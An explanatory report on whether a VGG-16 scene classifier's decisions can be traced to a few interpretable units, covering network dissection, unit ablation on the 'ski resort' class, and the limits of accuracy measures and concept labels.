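# Can a scene classifier's decisions be traced to a few interpretable neurons?

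## The scene classifier, its units and the question

A scene classifier is a program that takes a photograph and outputs the kind of place it shows, such as a kitchen, runway or ski resort. It is usually a neural network, which computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs, not from a programmer. Someone who has the weights can follow every step and still not have an explanation of the answer that a person would understand. Interpretability research looks for such explanations, and some of it studies hidden units, the small components between a network's input and output. If some units respond to things with names, such as snow or beds, then perhaps a few of them account for the label a photograph receives.

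Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They used a version of VGG-16, a 2014 network design, that other researchers had trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer almost eliminated the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other places. The meaning of this result depends on how the network works and how its accuracy is measured.

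### The photographs

The training data come from Places, a database that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues describe in *Places* (2016). They searched Google Images, Bing Images and Flickr for the names of scenes, pairing each name with 696 common adjectives ("messy", "sunny") to get varied results, and found about 60 million images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then looked through the candidates one category at a time and marked those that showed that kind of place. The team also merged 46 pairs of near-synonyms, including "ski lodge" and "ski resort", so photographs of a lodge and of a slope can carry the same label.

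Places365, the subset relevant here, has 1.80 million training photographs in 365 classes, with 3,068 to 5,000 per class. A separate validation set, not used in training, is used to measure accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report 50 validation photographs per class, but the dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 36,500 validation images in the released files. This is 100 per class, which matches the number Bau and colleagues give.

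Each photograph is labelled only with the name of its scene. Nobody outlined the objects in it, such as the snow in a ski resort or the bed in a bedroom. Zhou and colleagues started another of their networks from weights already trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are labelled mostly by object, but they trained their VGG-16 from scratch on the scene photographs. Any units in the VGG-16 that respond to objects therefore learned to do so without object labels.

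### From pixels to a label

VGG-16 takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. The image passes through 13 convolutional layers and then three fully connected layers.

A convolutional layer consists of filters. A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies at every position of its input in turn. At each position it takes the values in a window three cells wide and three cells high, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant. If the total is negative, the filter outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the total. In symbols, the output at position *p* is

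*a*(*p*) = max(0, *b* + Σ *w*(*v*, *d*) × *x*(*v*, *p* + *d*))

where *x* is the input, *v* runs over the input's channels (the three colours at first, the previous layer's filters later on), *d* runs over the nine cells of the window, *w* holds the weights and *b* is the constant. A total of 3.4 stays 3.4, and a total of −2.1 becomes 0. Without this rule about negative values the whole stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and depth would gain nothing.

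Researchers also call such a filter a neuron, a channel or a unit; this report uses "unit". A unit applies the same weights at every position of its input, so it produces a grid of numbers for each image, called its activation map. The values are high where the input closely fits the unit's weights. A unit in the first layer has only 27 weights and can respond to little more than a coloured edge. Units in later layers take the activation maps of earlier units as input, so they can respond to arrangements of edges and, in still later layers, to textures and larger forms.

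The 13 convolutional layers fall into five groups, with 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 units per layer. A pooling step follows each group. It divides every activation map into blocks of two by two cells and keeps only the largest value in each. This halves the width of the maps, from 224 cells to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. The smaller maps record the location of features less precisely, but they leave room for more units to detect what is in the image.

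The last convolutional layer is conv5_3, the third layer of the fifth group. It has 512 units, each with a 14 by 14 activation map, so it describes a photograph with 512 × 196 = 100,352 numbers. Each cell of the map corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, but tracing the windows back through all the earlier layers shows that its value depends on a region 196 pixels wide, which is most of the photograph. A conv5_3 unit that responds where there is snow may therefore be responding partly to the sky or the trees around it.

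After a last round of pooling, 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers go into the first of three fully connected layers, in which every unit has its own weight for every incoming number. The first two layers have 4,096 units each and again turn negative totals into zero. The third has 365 units, each of which outputs a score for one scene. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the scene with the highest probability is the network's answer.

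The weights alone do not determine how much a particular conv5_3 unit contributes to "ski resort", so finding out requires intervening on the unit. The first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 49 remaining positions, so a strong response at the bottom of the picture can affect the label differently from the same response at the top. Two layers between conv5_3 and the scores also cut off negative values, so how much a unit adds depends on what the other units output for the same photograph.

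Training starts with random values for all of the network's weights, about 136 million. It runs batches of photographs through the network and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the correct labels more probable. Training does not reward a unit for responding to something a person could name.

Bau and colleagues report that the classifier is correct on 53.3% of the validation photographs, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. Zhou and colleagues had reported 55.24% for their VGG-16 after averaging its scores over ten crops of each image, which may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues also warn that counting only the top answer may be a poor measure for scenes, since one photograph can show several kinds of place. For one picture labelled "aquarium", the network's first three answers were restaurant, ice cream parlor and coffee shop. The correct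 label was among the five highest-scoring ones for 84.91% of the validation photographs. Some of the errors therefore come from the labels rather than the network. An explanation of the network's decisions still has to cover the wrong ones, which accuracy figures don't describe.

### Removing units and measuring the damage

The standard intervention is ablation, which removes a unit by fixing its output, at zero unless stated otherwise, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For a conv5_3 unit, this sets all 196 cells of its map to zero for every photograph. A unit also outputs zero wherever its input does not fit its weights, so the later layers receive the same values as if the unit had responded to nothing in the picture.

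Bau and colleagues did not retrain the network after removing units, so their ablations test whether the network, as it stands, depends on those units. Earlier work on compressing networks had shown that one can delete many units and recover the overall accuracy by further training, but this shows only that a network can learn to do without the deleted units.

How large the damage looks then depends on the measure, and this literature uses three.

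All-class accuracy, such as the 53.3% above, is the share of all images that the network labels correctly when choosing among the 365 classes. Class accuracy is the share of one class's images that it labels correctly. Balanced single-class accuracy, the measure behind the ski-resort result, treats the network as a yes-or-no test for one class and gives equal weight to images in the class and images outside it. Bau and colleagues describe it in words, as accuracy on a balanced two-way problem. The usual formula is the average of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate.

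In an invented example, the network gives the label "ski resort" to 70 of the 100 ski-resort photographs in the validation set, a hit rate of 70%, and to 91 of the 36,400 other photographs, a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Its balanced accuracy is (70% + 99.75%) / 2, or 84.9%. A useless test that answered "no" to every photograph would be right on 99.73% of the 36,500, slightly more than the network's 99.67%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

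Now suppose that someone removes a set of units and the hits fall from 70 to 10, while every other answer stays the same.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 70% | 10% |
| Balanced single-class accuracy | 84.9% | 54.9% |
| All-class accuracy | 53.3% | 53.1% |

A large drop in accuracy on one class hardly changes all-class accuracy, because the class makes up only one photograph in 365. A study that reports only all-class accuracy can therefore miss a unit on which a single class depends heavily. Balanced accuracy can also mislead, because its useful range begins at 50%. The network assigns 36,500 labels across 365 classes, an average of 100 per class, so the false-alarm rate for a typical class cannot be much above a quarter of one percent. Balanced accuracy is then close to 50% plus half the class accuracy, and a figure in the low eighties means that the network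 misses about a third of the photographs in the class.

### Three claims in one

Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detectors in conv5_3 break the classification of a scene "into simpler sub-problems". On this reading the network recognises a ski resort by way of snow, mountains and the like. The conclusion contains three claims, and each could be true while another is false:

1. Dependence: the network's ability to recognise a given class rests on a few units.
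2. Match: those units respond to concepts that people recognise.
3. Use: the network reaches its decision by means of those concepts.

Dependence and match could each hold without the other. Twenty units might carry nearly all the network's information about ski resorts, yet the image regions that excite them most might have nothing in common that anyone could name. Or a unit might detect snow very reliably while a hundred others carried the same information in a less tidy form, so removing it would have almost no effect.

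Use is the hardest to establish, because it can fail even when the other two hold. A unit's strongest responses might all be to snow, and removing the unit might ruin the network's recognition of ski resorts. But its weaker responses, which are far more numerous, might be to something else, such as the thin dark lines of ski lifts against a pale background. If the later layers relied mainly on those weaker responses, the label "snow" would be correct for the unit's strongest responses but would misdescribe how the network recognises ski resorts.

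Bau and colleagues match units to concepts using network dissection, which labels each unit with the visual concept whose image regions best fit the unit's strongest activations. Ablation gives evidence about whether the classifier's decisions depend on a unit. Neither method directly tests whether the classifier uses the concept, and that claim is an inference from the other two.

Explaining a class also differs from explaining a photograph, because the accuracy measures above are averages over many images. If removing four units lowers class accuracy from 70% to 40%, then on balance 30 photographs in 100 have lost their correct label. The other 40 kept theirs, so the four units were not necessary for those photographs. "The network recognises ski resorts by their snow" may be a fair summary of the class but false of a particular picture of a lodge in summer. Explaining why one photograph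 received its label requires looking at the units' outputs for that photograph and removing units to see whether its label changes.

Bau and colleagues took one photograph of a ski resort that the network labelled correctly and computed a change to its pixels, too slight for a person to see, that changed the label to "bedroom". On the altered picture, the units for snow, mountain, house and tree responded less, and the units for beds, people's heads and sofas responded more, in places where there were no such objects. This shows which units changed along with the label. To learn whether they caused the change, one would have to restore their original values on the altered picture and see whether the label returned to "ski resort".

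Their approach also differs from salience maps, which mark the pixels in a photograph that most affect the answer. A map that highlights the lower half of a ski slope doesn't show whether the network treated the white area as snow or merely as brightness. Bau and colleagues want to know what the network responds to, which is a more ambitious aim and makes it much more important that a unit's label is correct.

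Researchers disagree about how far a few interpretable neurons can explain a scene classifier's decisions. Bau and colleagues hold that hidden units learn to detect objects, and that the network recognises each scene through a small number of them. Others argue that a unit's selectivity (how much more strongly it responds to one class than to the rest) does not show how much the network depends on it. A third group thinks networks spread each concept over many units, so single units are the wrong parts to look for.

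## First view: hidden units come to detect objects

The idea that a scene classifier contains object detectors predates the ski-resort experiment. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) proposed it in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* for a smaller convolutional neural network (CNN) trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene. The network used the AlexNet design, which has five convolutional layers compared with VGG-16's thirteen, and classified 50.0% of test photographs correctly. They compared it with a second network of the same design, trained on the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet.

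They chose scenes because the parts of a scene are fairly obvious. A bedroom has a bed, a lamp, walls and a floor. The parts of a face or a dog that help a network most may have no names, so a researcher would struggle to recognise them inside the network. A scene classifier could also rely on texture or overall layout, without detecting any objects.

Zhou and colleagues first tested which parts of a picture the network relies on. They took photographs in which people had outlined the objects and deleted one object at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network gave a wrong label. The bed was among the last objects left in 87% of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Bookcases remained in 96% of bookstores, and paintings in 81% of art galleries. The network's answer therefore depends heavily on the regions where certain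 objects are. This could be true even if no single unit responded to beds or bookcases, so the team next examined the units.

### Labelling units by hand

The researchers ran 200,000 images through the network and kept the ones that produced the strongest responses in each unit. To find which part of an image had activated the unit, they covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels, recorded how much the unit's output changed, and repeated this at about 5,000 positions per image. In pool5, the pooling step after the last convolutional layer, the region that affected a unit's output was on average 72 pixels wide, although the network's architecture allows a width of 195.

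Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the regions that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. Zhou and colleagues also included three decoys, images to which the unit responded very weakly, to catch careless workers. A unit's precision is the share of regions that fit the theme. They counted a unit as having a clear meaning if its precision was above 75%, or more than 45 of the 60 regions. About 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold.

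Precision in this sense says how pure a unit's strongest responses are. A unit could score 100% for "lamp" and still ignore most lamps.

Among the units that passed, those in early layers responded mostly to colours and simple elements, and those in later layers more often to objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network had been trained on object labels. Of the 256 units in pool5, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, each to a particular type. Another 115 detected no object. Zhou and colleagues suggested that these might reflect incomplete training, or that the network might also represent scenes by texture or parts. They did not rule out that such representations work alongside the object detectors.

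### Why scene labels would produce object detectors

The network is trained only to name scenes, yet some of its units come to detect lamps. Such units might develop for the objects that appear most often in its training images, or for the objects that best tell one scene from another. Zhou and colleagues compared these explanations on 8,220 fully outlined photographs of the same 205 kinds of scene. They counted how often each object occurs and for how many kinds of scene it is the most informative object. The number of pool5 units per object had a correlation of 0.54 with the first count and 0.84 with the second.

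This fits the way training works. Bedrooms and offices both have walls, so a unit that responds to walls does little to tell them apart, whereas a unit that responds to beds helps a great deal. However, the figures are correlations within one network, and they explain which objects get units better than they explain why any object gets its own unit.

Later comparisons support the idea that the training task influences what units detect. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, and two other dog units switched to horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as "pasture" and "corral". Just over half of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept their concept, and many of the others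 switched to one that looked similar in shape, texture or colour. Another network, trained to add colour to grey photographs, never received colour as input and developed almost no colour units.

### Network dissection step by step

Labelling by hand is slow, and newer networks have many more units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers' free descriptions with an automatic comparison against images in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For the VGG-16 scene classifier, Bau and colleagues changed the method in 2020. A segmentation model, which is a separate network that assigns concepts to pixels, now did the marking, so they could use the classifier's own validation photographs. The 2020 version has six steps for each unit:

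1. Run the validation photographs through the classifier and record the unit's activation map for each one.
2. Enlarge each map to a finer grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between cells with weighted averages of the nearest ones.
3. Find the threshold that the unit's output exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all photographs. The positions above it form the unit's active region.
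4. Let the segmentation model mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears in the same photographs.
5. For every concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the active region and the marked region.
6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count the match only if the IoU is at least 4%.

The formula in the fifth step is

IoU(*u*, *c*) = P[*s*(*x*, *p*) = 1 and *a*(*x*, *p*) > *t*] / P[*s*(*x*, *p*) = 1 or *a*(*x*, *p*) > *t*]

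where *a*(*x*, *p*) is the output of unit *u* at position *p* of photograph *x*, *t* is the unit's threshold, and *s*(*x*, *p*) is 1 where the segmentation model finds concept *c* and 0 elsewhere. P is the share of all positions in all photographs, so the calculation pools the whole set and does not average over pictures.

In an invented example, 100 photographs have 10,000 pixels each, or one million in all. The unit's active region is the top 1%, or 10,000 pixels. The segmentation model marks three concepts as follows.

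| Concept | Pixels marked | Overlap with active region | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30,000 | 6,000 | 34,000 | 17.6% |
| White | 120,000 | 8,000 | 122,000 | 6.6% |
| Mountain | 50,000 | 3,000 | 57,000 | 5.3% |

The union for snow is 10,000 + 30,000 − 6,000 = 34,000, so its IoU is 6,000 / 34,000, or 17.6%. The unit gets the label "snow", although more of its active region is white (80%) than snow (60%). White has a lower IoU because so much of the white in the photographs lies outside that region. All three concepts exceed the 4% threshold, but the method keeps only the one with the highest IoU.

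The fixed size of the active region also limits the score. Snow covers 30,000 pixels and the active region only 10,000, so a unit whose whole active region lay on snow would still score only 33%. The IoU cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger, so a concept that covers more than 25% of all pixels, or less than 0.04%, cannot reach the 4% mark. Low scores are therefore normal for this method, and scores for concepts of very different sizes are hard to compare.

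In 2017 Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels for units in the AlexNet scene classifier against human judgement. Raters looked at 15 images per unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The check covered only units for which people had already agreed on a meaning, 194 of the 256 in the last layer, so it did not test the method's labels for the rest. In a longer 2017 paper, Zhou and colleagues break down the last-layer result by kind of concept. Raters accepted 75% of the automatic object labels but only 39% of the texture labels.

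### The concepts in conv5_3

In conv5_3, Bau and colleagues found units that matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of different concepts, several of which, such as "airplane" and "head", have more than one matching unit.

*Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021), a doctoral thesis, lists the matches by name. The objects include bed, bookcase, washer, horse, waterfall and swimming pool, as well as snow, grass and road, which most people would call surfaces. The 2020 method counted the top, bottom, left and right half of every object class as parts, and 19 of the 22 part matches are such halves, like the top of a house or the bottom of a tree. Only head, leg and cloud are parts in the ordinary sense. Sky and wall appear only as halves, perhaps because a whole sky or wall is too large for its IoU to get very high.

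| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Two layers earlier, in conv5_1, the network has units for just over half as many object classes but three more parts. Of all 13 convolutional layers, conv5_3 has the most object classes and conv5_1 has the most parts. This is roughly what we would expect if the network detected objects by combining smaller pieces, although the difference in parts is small.

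The best-documented case is unit 150, which the method labels "airplane". Five of the 365 scene classes concern aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but their photographs do not always show an airplane. The unit's IoU with airplanes is 9.0%. Bau and colleagues then tested it on photographs from ImageNet, which the classifier was not trained on and which has two airplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane". They called a photograph an airplane if the unit's output exceeded 23.4 anywhere in it. This rule distinguished the two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

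That is a lot of information about airplanes for one of 512 units in a network trained without airplane labels, and it carries over to a different kind of photograph. But the word "detector" overstates what the unit can do. If the rule were equally accurate on photographs with and without airplanes, it would miss one in seven of the airplane photographs and respond to one in seven of the others. The airplane photographs come from two ImageNet classes and the others from 998, so about 84 photographs without an airplane would exceed the threshold for every one with an airplane.

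The IoU supports the same conclusion. Airplanes probably cover less than 1% of the pixels in the scene photographs, since so few classes concern aviation. If so, an IoU of 9.0% means that at most about a sixth of the unit's active region lies on anything the segmentation model marks as an airplane. The unit responds to airplanes much more than to most things, but it also responds to much else.

### Whether single units are special

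Units could match concepts without being the natural parts of the network. A layer's output at one position is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Almost any direction in that space might match a concept. Bau and colleagues call this the default assumption, because Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. The alternative is that training aligns individual units with meaningful concepts.

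To decide between the two, Bau and colleagues rotated the axes. With two units the operation is simple. Let *s* be the output of a snow unit and *b* the output of a bed unit, and define two new axes:

*u* = (*s* + *b*) / √2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*) / √2

A snowy position with *s* = 10 and *b* = 0 becomes *u* = 7.1 and *v* = 7.1. A position on a bed, with *s* = 0 and *b* = 10, becomes *u* = 7.1 and *v* = −7.1. The axis *u* responds equally to snow and beds, so it matches neither concept well, although *v* still singles out snow in this small example. No information is lost, since (*u* + *v*) / √2 gives back *s* exactly. The experiment used 256 units from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 205 kinds of scene, and each new axis mixed all 256 units with random positive and negative weights.

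Network dissection matched 80% fewer concepts after the rotation. If concepts were easy to find along any axis, it should have matched about as many as before, though perhaps different ones. With partial rotations, it matched fewer concepts the further the axes turned. For one comparison, Bau's thesis reports 72 concepts for the original units and 18 for the random axes, a fall of 75%. Object concepts fell from 32 to 5, and texture concepts from 25 to 10.

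The rotation does not affect how well the network can classify. If *g* stands for the later layers, *f* for the earlier ones and *Q* for the rotation, then a network that undoes the rotation before applying the later layers, *g*(*Q*ᵀ*Qf*(*x*)), gives the same answers as *g*(*f*(*x*)) for every photograph *x*. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated values. They took an AlexNet trained on the 365 classes, which classified 50.3% of photographs correctly, froze its convolutional layers and retrained its three fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units as input and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. They repeated the full rotation ten times on this network and on one trained on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

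So training produces the match between units and concepts, but accurate classification does not require it. Training choices can also weaken the match. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's values during training, raised accuracy on the 205 scene classes from 50.0% to 50.5% but left far fewer interpretable units. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more freely as the network learns. If they are right, how well we can interpret a classifier unit by unit depends partly on technical choices unrelated to scenes.

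The experiment also suggests why earlier researchers had seen no difference between single units and random combinations of units. One random combination responded most strongly to images that all seemed to show heads, yet over the whole image collection its IoU with heads was lower than that of the best single unit. A handful of top images can make a direction look more consistent than it is. However, the experiment compared single units only with random directions. A combination chosen to fit a concept might do better than any single unit, and the 2017 researchers themselves expected that concepts would often align with several units together. Researchers who think that networks spread concepts over many units start from that possibility.

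### Reading one decision through its units

The 2017 work also tried to explain individual answers. Zhou and colleagues took the last-layer outputs of ResNet-152, a much deeper scene network, summed each unit's activation map into one number, and trained a simple linear classifier on those numbers to recognise human activities. The score for an activity is then a plain sum:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

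where *x* is a unit's summed output for the photograph and *w* is the weight that the linear classifier gives to that unit for that activity. Each product is the unit's exact contribution, so ranking the products shows which units produced the answer. For a photograph that the classifier labelled "fishing", the leading units carried the labels person, tree, river and water. Another photograph showed gardening, but the classifier answered "cutting vegetables", and one of the leading units was a table unit that had responded to the ground.

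This comes close to tracing a decision to a few named units, and it works for mistakes as well as correct answers. It requires that no layer lie between the units and the score, so it would not work for conv5_3 in VGG-16. The explanation also depends on the labels being correct. If the "table" unit actually responds to flat brown surfaces, then its response to the ground was not an error, and the explanation of the classifier's failure is wrong.

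### The limits of the labels

Network dissection can only give labels from its list of concepts. Zhou and colleagues mention that a unit might detect the corner of a room, which their list lacked. A unit might also detect something finer than any listed concept, such as the leg of a wooden stool, and would then score poorly on "chair". The label for unit 208 of conv5_3 fits the regions where the unit is active but is too broad. The method labels it "person top", the upper half of a person, but Bau describes it as specific to people wearing hats and reports that it does not respond strongly to people without them.

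The segmentation model introduces errors into the scores. Bau and colleagues report that its mean IoU is 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. A unit that followed an object's outline perfectly would score lower wherever the model drew that outline wrongly. Errors could also raise a unit's score if the model and the unit confused the same two things. The human-made outlines used in the 2017 version avoid this problem, but they restrict the test to a separate collection of images.

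The threshold has the largest influence on what a label means. The top 1% averages about two of the 196 cells in a conv5_3 map per photograph, and activations below that level don't affect the label. The 2017 version used only the top 0.5%. Zhou and colleagues tried other values on AlexNet and found that looser thresholds gave more units generic labels, such as colours and textures. For example, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses at the strict threshold, but the best match for both at a loose one was the colour brown.

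Zhou and colleagues defend the strict threshold because it shows the specific concepts to which a unit is most sensitive. But the later layers also receive weaker responses, and for these two units those responses track the color brown at least as well as they track paintings or horses. Critics of the labels have since examined these weaker responses in detail.

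## First view, tested: removing the units that matter for "ski resort"

A unit's concept label does not show whether the classifier depends on that unit. Bau and colleagues therefore removed units from conv5_3 to find out, for each kind of scene, which units the network needs and whether those units are enough by themselves. Earlier researchers had mostly measured how removing a unit changes accuracy over all classes, but Bau notes that the effect of one unit on that measure tends to be negligible.

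### Ranking units one at a time, removing them in groups

To find the units that matter for "ski resort", Bau and colleagues removed a single unit, ran training photographs through the network and measured the balanced single-class accuracy. They did this for each of the 512 units in turn. If *A*(*S*) is the accuracy that remains after removing a set of units *S*, the importance of unit *u* is

*I*(*u*) = *A*(∅) − *A*({*u*})

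where ∅ stands for removing nothing. Sorting the units by this number gives a ranking, from the unit whose loss does the most damage to the one whose loss does the least. The team then moved to the validation photographs and removed units in groups, taking more and more of them from the top of the ranking or from the bottom.

Measuring the damage on new photographs guards against counting luck as an effect. Among 512 units, some will seem important by luck, because removing them happens to change the classifier's decision on a few borderline photographs in one collection.

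Testing units one at a time is also a shortcut. It takes only 512 tests, while there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512. But it can miss units that duplicate each other, since removing either one alone does little harm. Some other set of 20 might therefore do more damage than the one Bau and colleagues found, so their result is a lower bound on the most damage that removing 20 units can do.

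### The ski-resort result

Network dissection labels the four most important units snow, mountain, house and tree. The ranking does not use these labels, so the procedure does not favour units with sensible ones. Bau and colleagues say that all four concepts "seem salient to ski resort scenes", but they judged this by eye after seeing the list. Snow is stronger evidence than house or tree, because it is typical of only a few of the 365 classes, while houses and trees appear in a great many. A stricter test would be to predict the ranking in advance from how much more often each concept occurs in ski-resort photographs than in others.

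| Units removed | Units left | Balanced accuracy, "ski resort" | All-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 508 | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 492 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Chance on the balanced measure is 50%, so the complete network scores 31.4 points above chance. Removing the top four units eliminates 17.4 of those points (55%), and removing the top 20 eliminates 27.9 (89%). With only those 20 units left in the layer, the network still scores 27.7 points above chance, or 88% of the original margin.

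Even among the 20 units, a few cause most of the damage. The first four account for 4.4 points each on average, and the other sixteen for about 0.7 each. The main article's ski-resort analysis gives concepts only for the first four, so an explanation in terms of snow, mountains, houses and trees covers a little over half of the network's performance on this class.

Removing the 20 units tests whether they are necessary for recognizing ski resorts, and removing the other 492 tests whether the 20 are sufficient. Removing the 20 would have done little harm if the other 492 had carried the same information about ski resorts, and the 20 would have been useless alone if they had worked only in combination with the rest. The 492 units alone score 3.5 points above chance, and adding them to the 20 raises accuracy by 3.7 points. Their contribution is almost the same in both cases, so these scores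 show little sign that the two groups duplicate or depend on each other.

### From scores to photographs

The number of photographs these percentages represent depends on the rule for scoring an answer as "yes" or "no", which Bau and colleagues do not specify in the article. The simplest rule would count an answer as "yes" when "ski resort" is the network's top label.

The size of the scores fits this rule, though that doesn't prove the researchers used it. Under the top-label rule, the average hit rate over all classes equals the all-class accuracy, 53.3%. Each wrong label is a false alarm for exactly one class, so the average false-alarm rate is 0.13%. The average class would then score (53.3% + 99.87%) / 2, or 76.6%. A rule that said "yes" whenever a class was among the network's five highest scores would give an average of about 92%. The "ski resort" score of 81.4% is much closer to the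 top-label average.

Suppose that rule is the right one. With *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the formula for balanced accuracy gives

*h* − *f* = 2*A* − 1

Because *f* is tiny, the complete network's 81.4% corresponds to a hit rate of about 63%, so it correctly labels about 63 of the 100 ski resorts in the validation set. Without the top four units it labels about 28 correctly, and without the top 20 about 7.

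Seven in a hundred is close to chance on the balanced scale but far above the 0.27% that random guessing would achieve. In *What is the Role of a Neuron?*, the guide to their published code, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) write that removing 20 units "can destroy the network's ability to detect a class", though "nearly destroy" would be more accurate for ski resorts.

Removing the 20 units lowers all-class accuracy from 53.3% to 52.6%, a net loss of about 250 correct classifications out of 36,500 photographs. Ski resorts account for about 56 of these. The other 200 or so come from other classes, so the units also affect how the network classifies other scenes. Averaged over the other 364 classes, the loss is about half a photograph per class. If it falls mainly on a few similar scenes, such as other snowy places, accuracy on those classes could drop noticeably.

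### What 77.7% can mean

The estimates so far assume few false alarms. That is reasonable while the network still labels half of all photographs correctly, but not when only 20 units are left. All-class accuracy is then 2.1%, so about 35,700 photographs have a wrong label. The network still assigns one of 365 labels to every photograph, and the only units left in this layer are the ones that matter most for ski resorts, so many of the wrong labels could be "ski resort".

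The balanced score cannot settle this. Under the top-label rule, each row of the following table gives 77.7%:

| Ski resorts labelled correctly, of 100 | Other photographs labelled "ski resort", of 36,400 | Share of "ski resort" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | about 220 | 20% |
| 60 | about 1,670 | 3.5% |
| 70 | about 5,310 | 1.3% |
| 80 | about 8,950 | 0.9% |

For comparison, if the complete network uses the label "ski resort" about as often as the average label, it applies it to roughly 63 ski resorts and 37 other places. In the top row of the table, the 20 units recognise ski resorts nearly as often as the full layer does, but make several times as many mistakes. In the bottom row, the network labels a quarter of all photographs as ski resorts.

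Even then the 20 units carry real information, because a score of 77.7% requires a gap of 55 points between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. But the classifier has to pick the right label out of 365, which is much harder than telling ski resorts from most other scenes. Supporting the claim that 20 units are enough to recognise a ski resort requires knowing the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

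The same weighting affects another finding. Bau and colleagues report that removing the least important units can raise single-class accuracy above that of the complete network. A likely reason is that some of these units support competing scenes, so removing them makes "ski resort" the top-scoring class more often. Each additional hit raises balanced accuracy by half a point, and it takes 364 additional false alarms to cancel that gain. Accuracy can therefore rise because the network applies the label more often, even if it is no better at recognising ski resorts.

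### How exact the figures are

The validation set has only 100 ski resort photographs, so the figures for this class are fairly rough. The standard error of a hit rate *h* measured on *n* photographs is √(*h*(1 − *h*) / *n*), which is 4.8 points for 63 hits in 100. The balanced score averages the hit rate with a second number that is measured very precisely, so its standard error is half as large, 2.4 points. The 95% range is about 77% to 86% for the complete network's 81.4%, and about 52% to 57% for the 53.5% that remains without the top 20 units.

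The drop is far too large to be an accident of sampling, but the shares are less certain. If removing units never makes the network recognise a ski resort it had missed, the top four units account for 35 of the 63 ski resorts that the complete network recognises. This is the 55% calculated above, but with so few photographs the 95% range is 43% to 67%. The top 20 units account for 56 of the 63, with a 95% range of 79% to 95%. Keeping only those 20 units loses 3.7 points, equivalent to seven or eight ski-resort photographs, and part of that loss could be noise.

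### The same test on all 365 classes

Ski resorts might have been an unusually favourable example, since few scenes have anything as distinctive as snow. Bau and colleagues repeated the procedure for every class, ranking the units again each time. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those 20 reduced accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

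These averages draw on all 36,500 validation photographs, so sampling error hardly matters. If the top-label rule applies and the average class starts at 76.6%, removing the top 20 units eliminates 89% of the margin above chance, and keeping only those units preserves 86% of it. The figures for ski resorts were 89% and 88%, so they are a typical class. The doubt about false alarms applies to every class when only 20 units remain. An average can also hide classes that depend on many more units, or on fewer.

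Classes must share many of their important units. Choosing the top 20 units for each of 365 classes makes 7,300 selections from only 512 units, so the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 classes. If classes shared no units, the layer would have enough for only 25 of them. Bau and colleagues report that different combinations of units support different classes, with some overlap, and that the important units mostly respond more strongly to photographs of the classes they support.

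This sharing of units across scenes is some of the best evidence for the paper's conclusion that the network divides scene recognition into simpler parts. A unit that responded only to ski resorts would already be detecting the whole scene. If the later layers put scenes together from objects, one would expect to find units like the tree unit, which helps with forests, parks and ski resorts.

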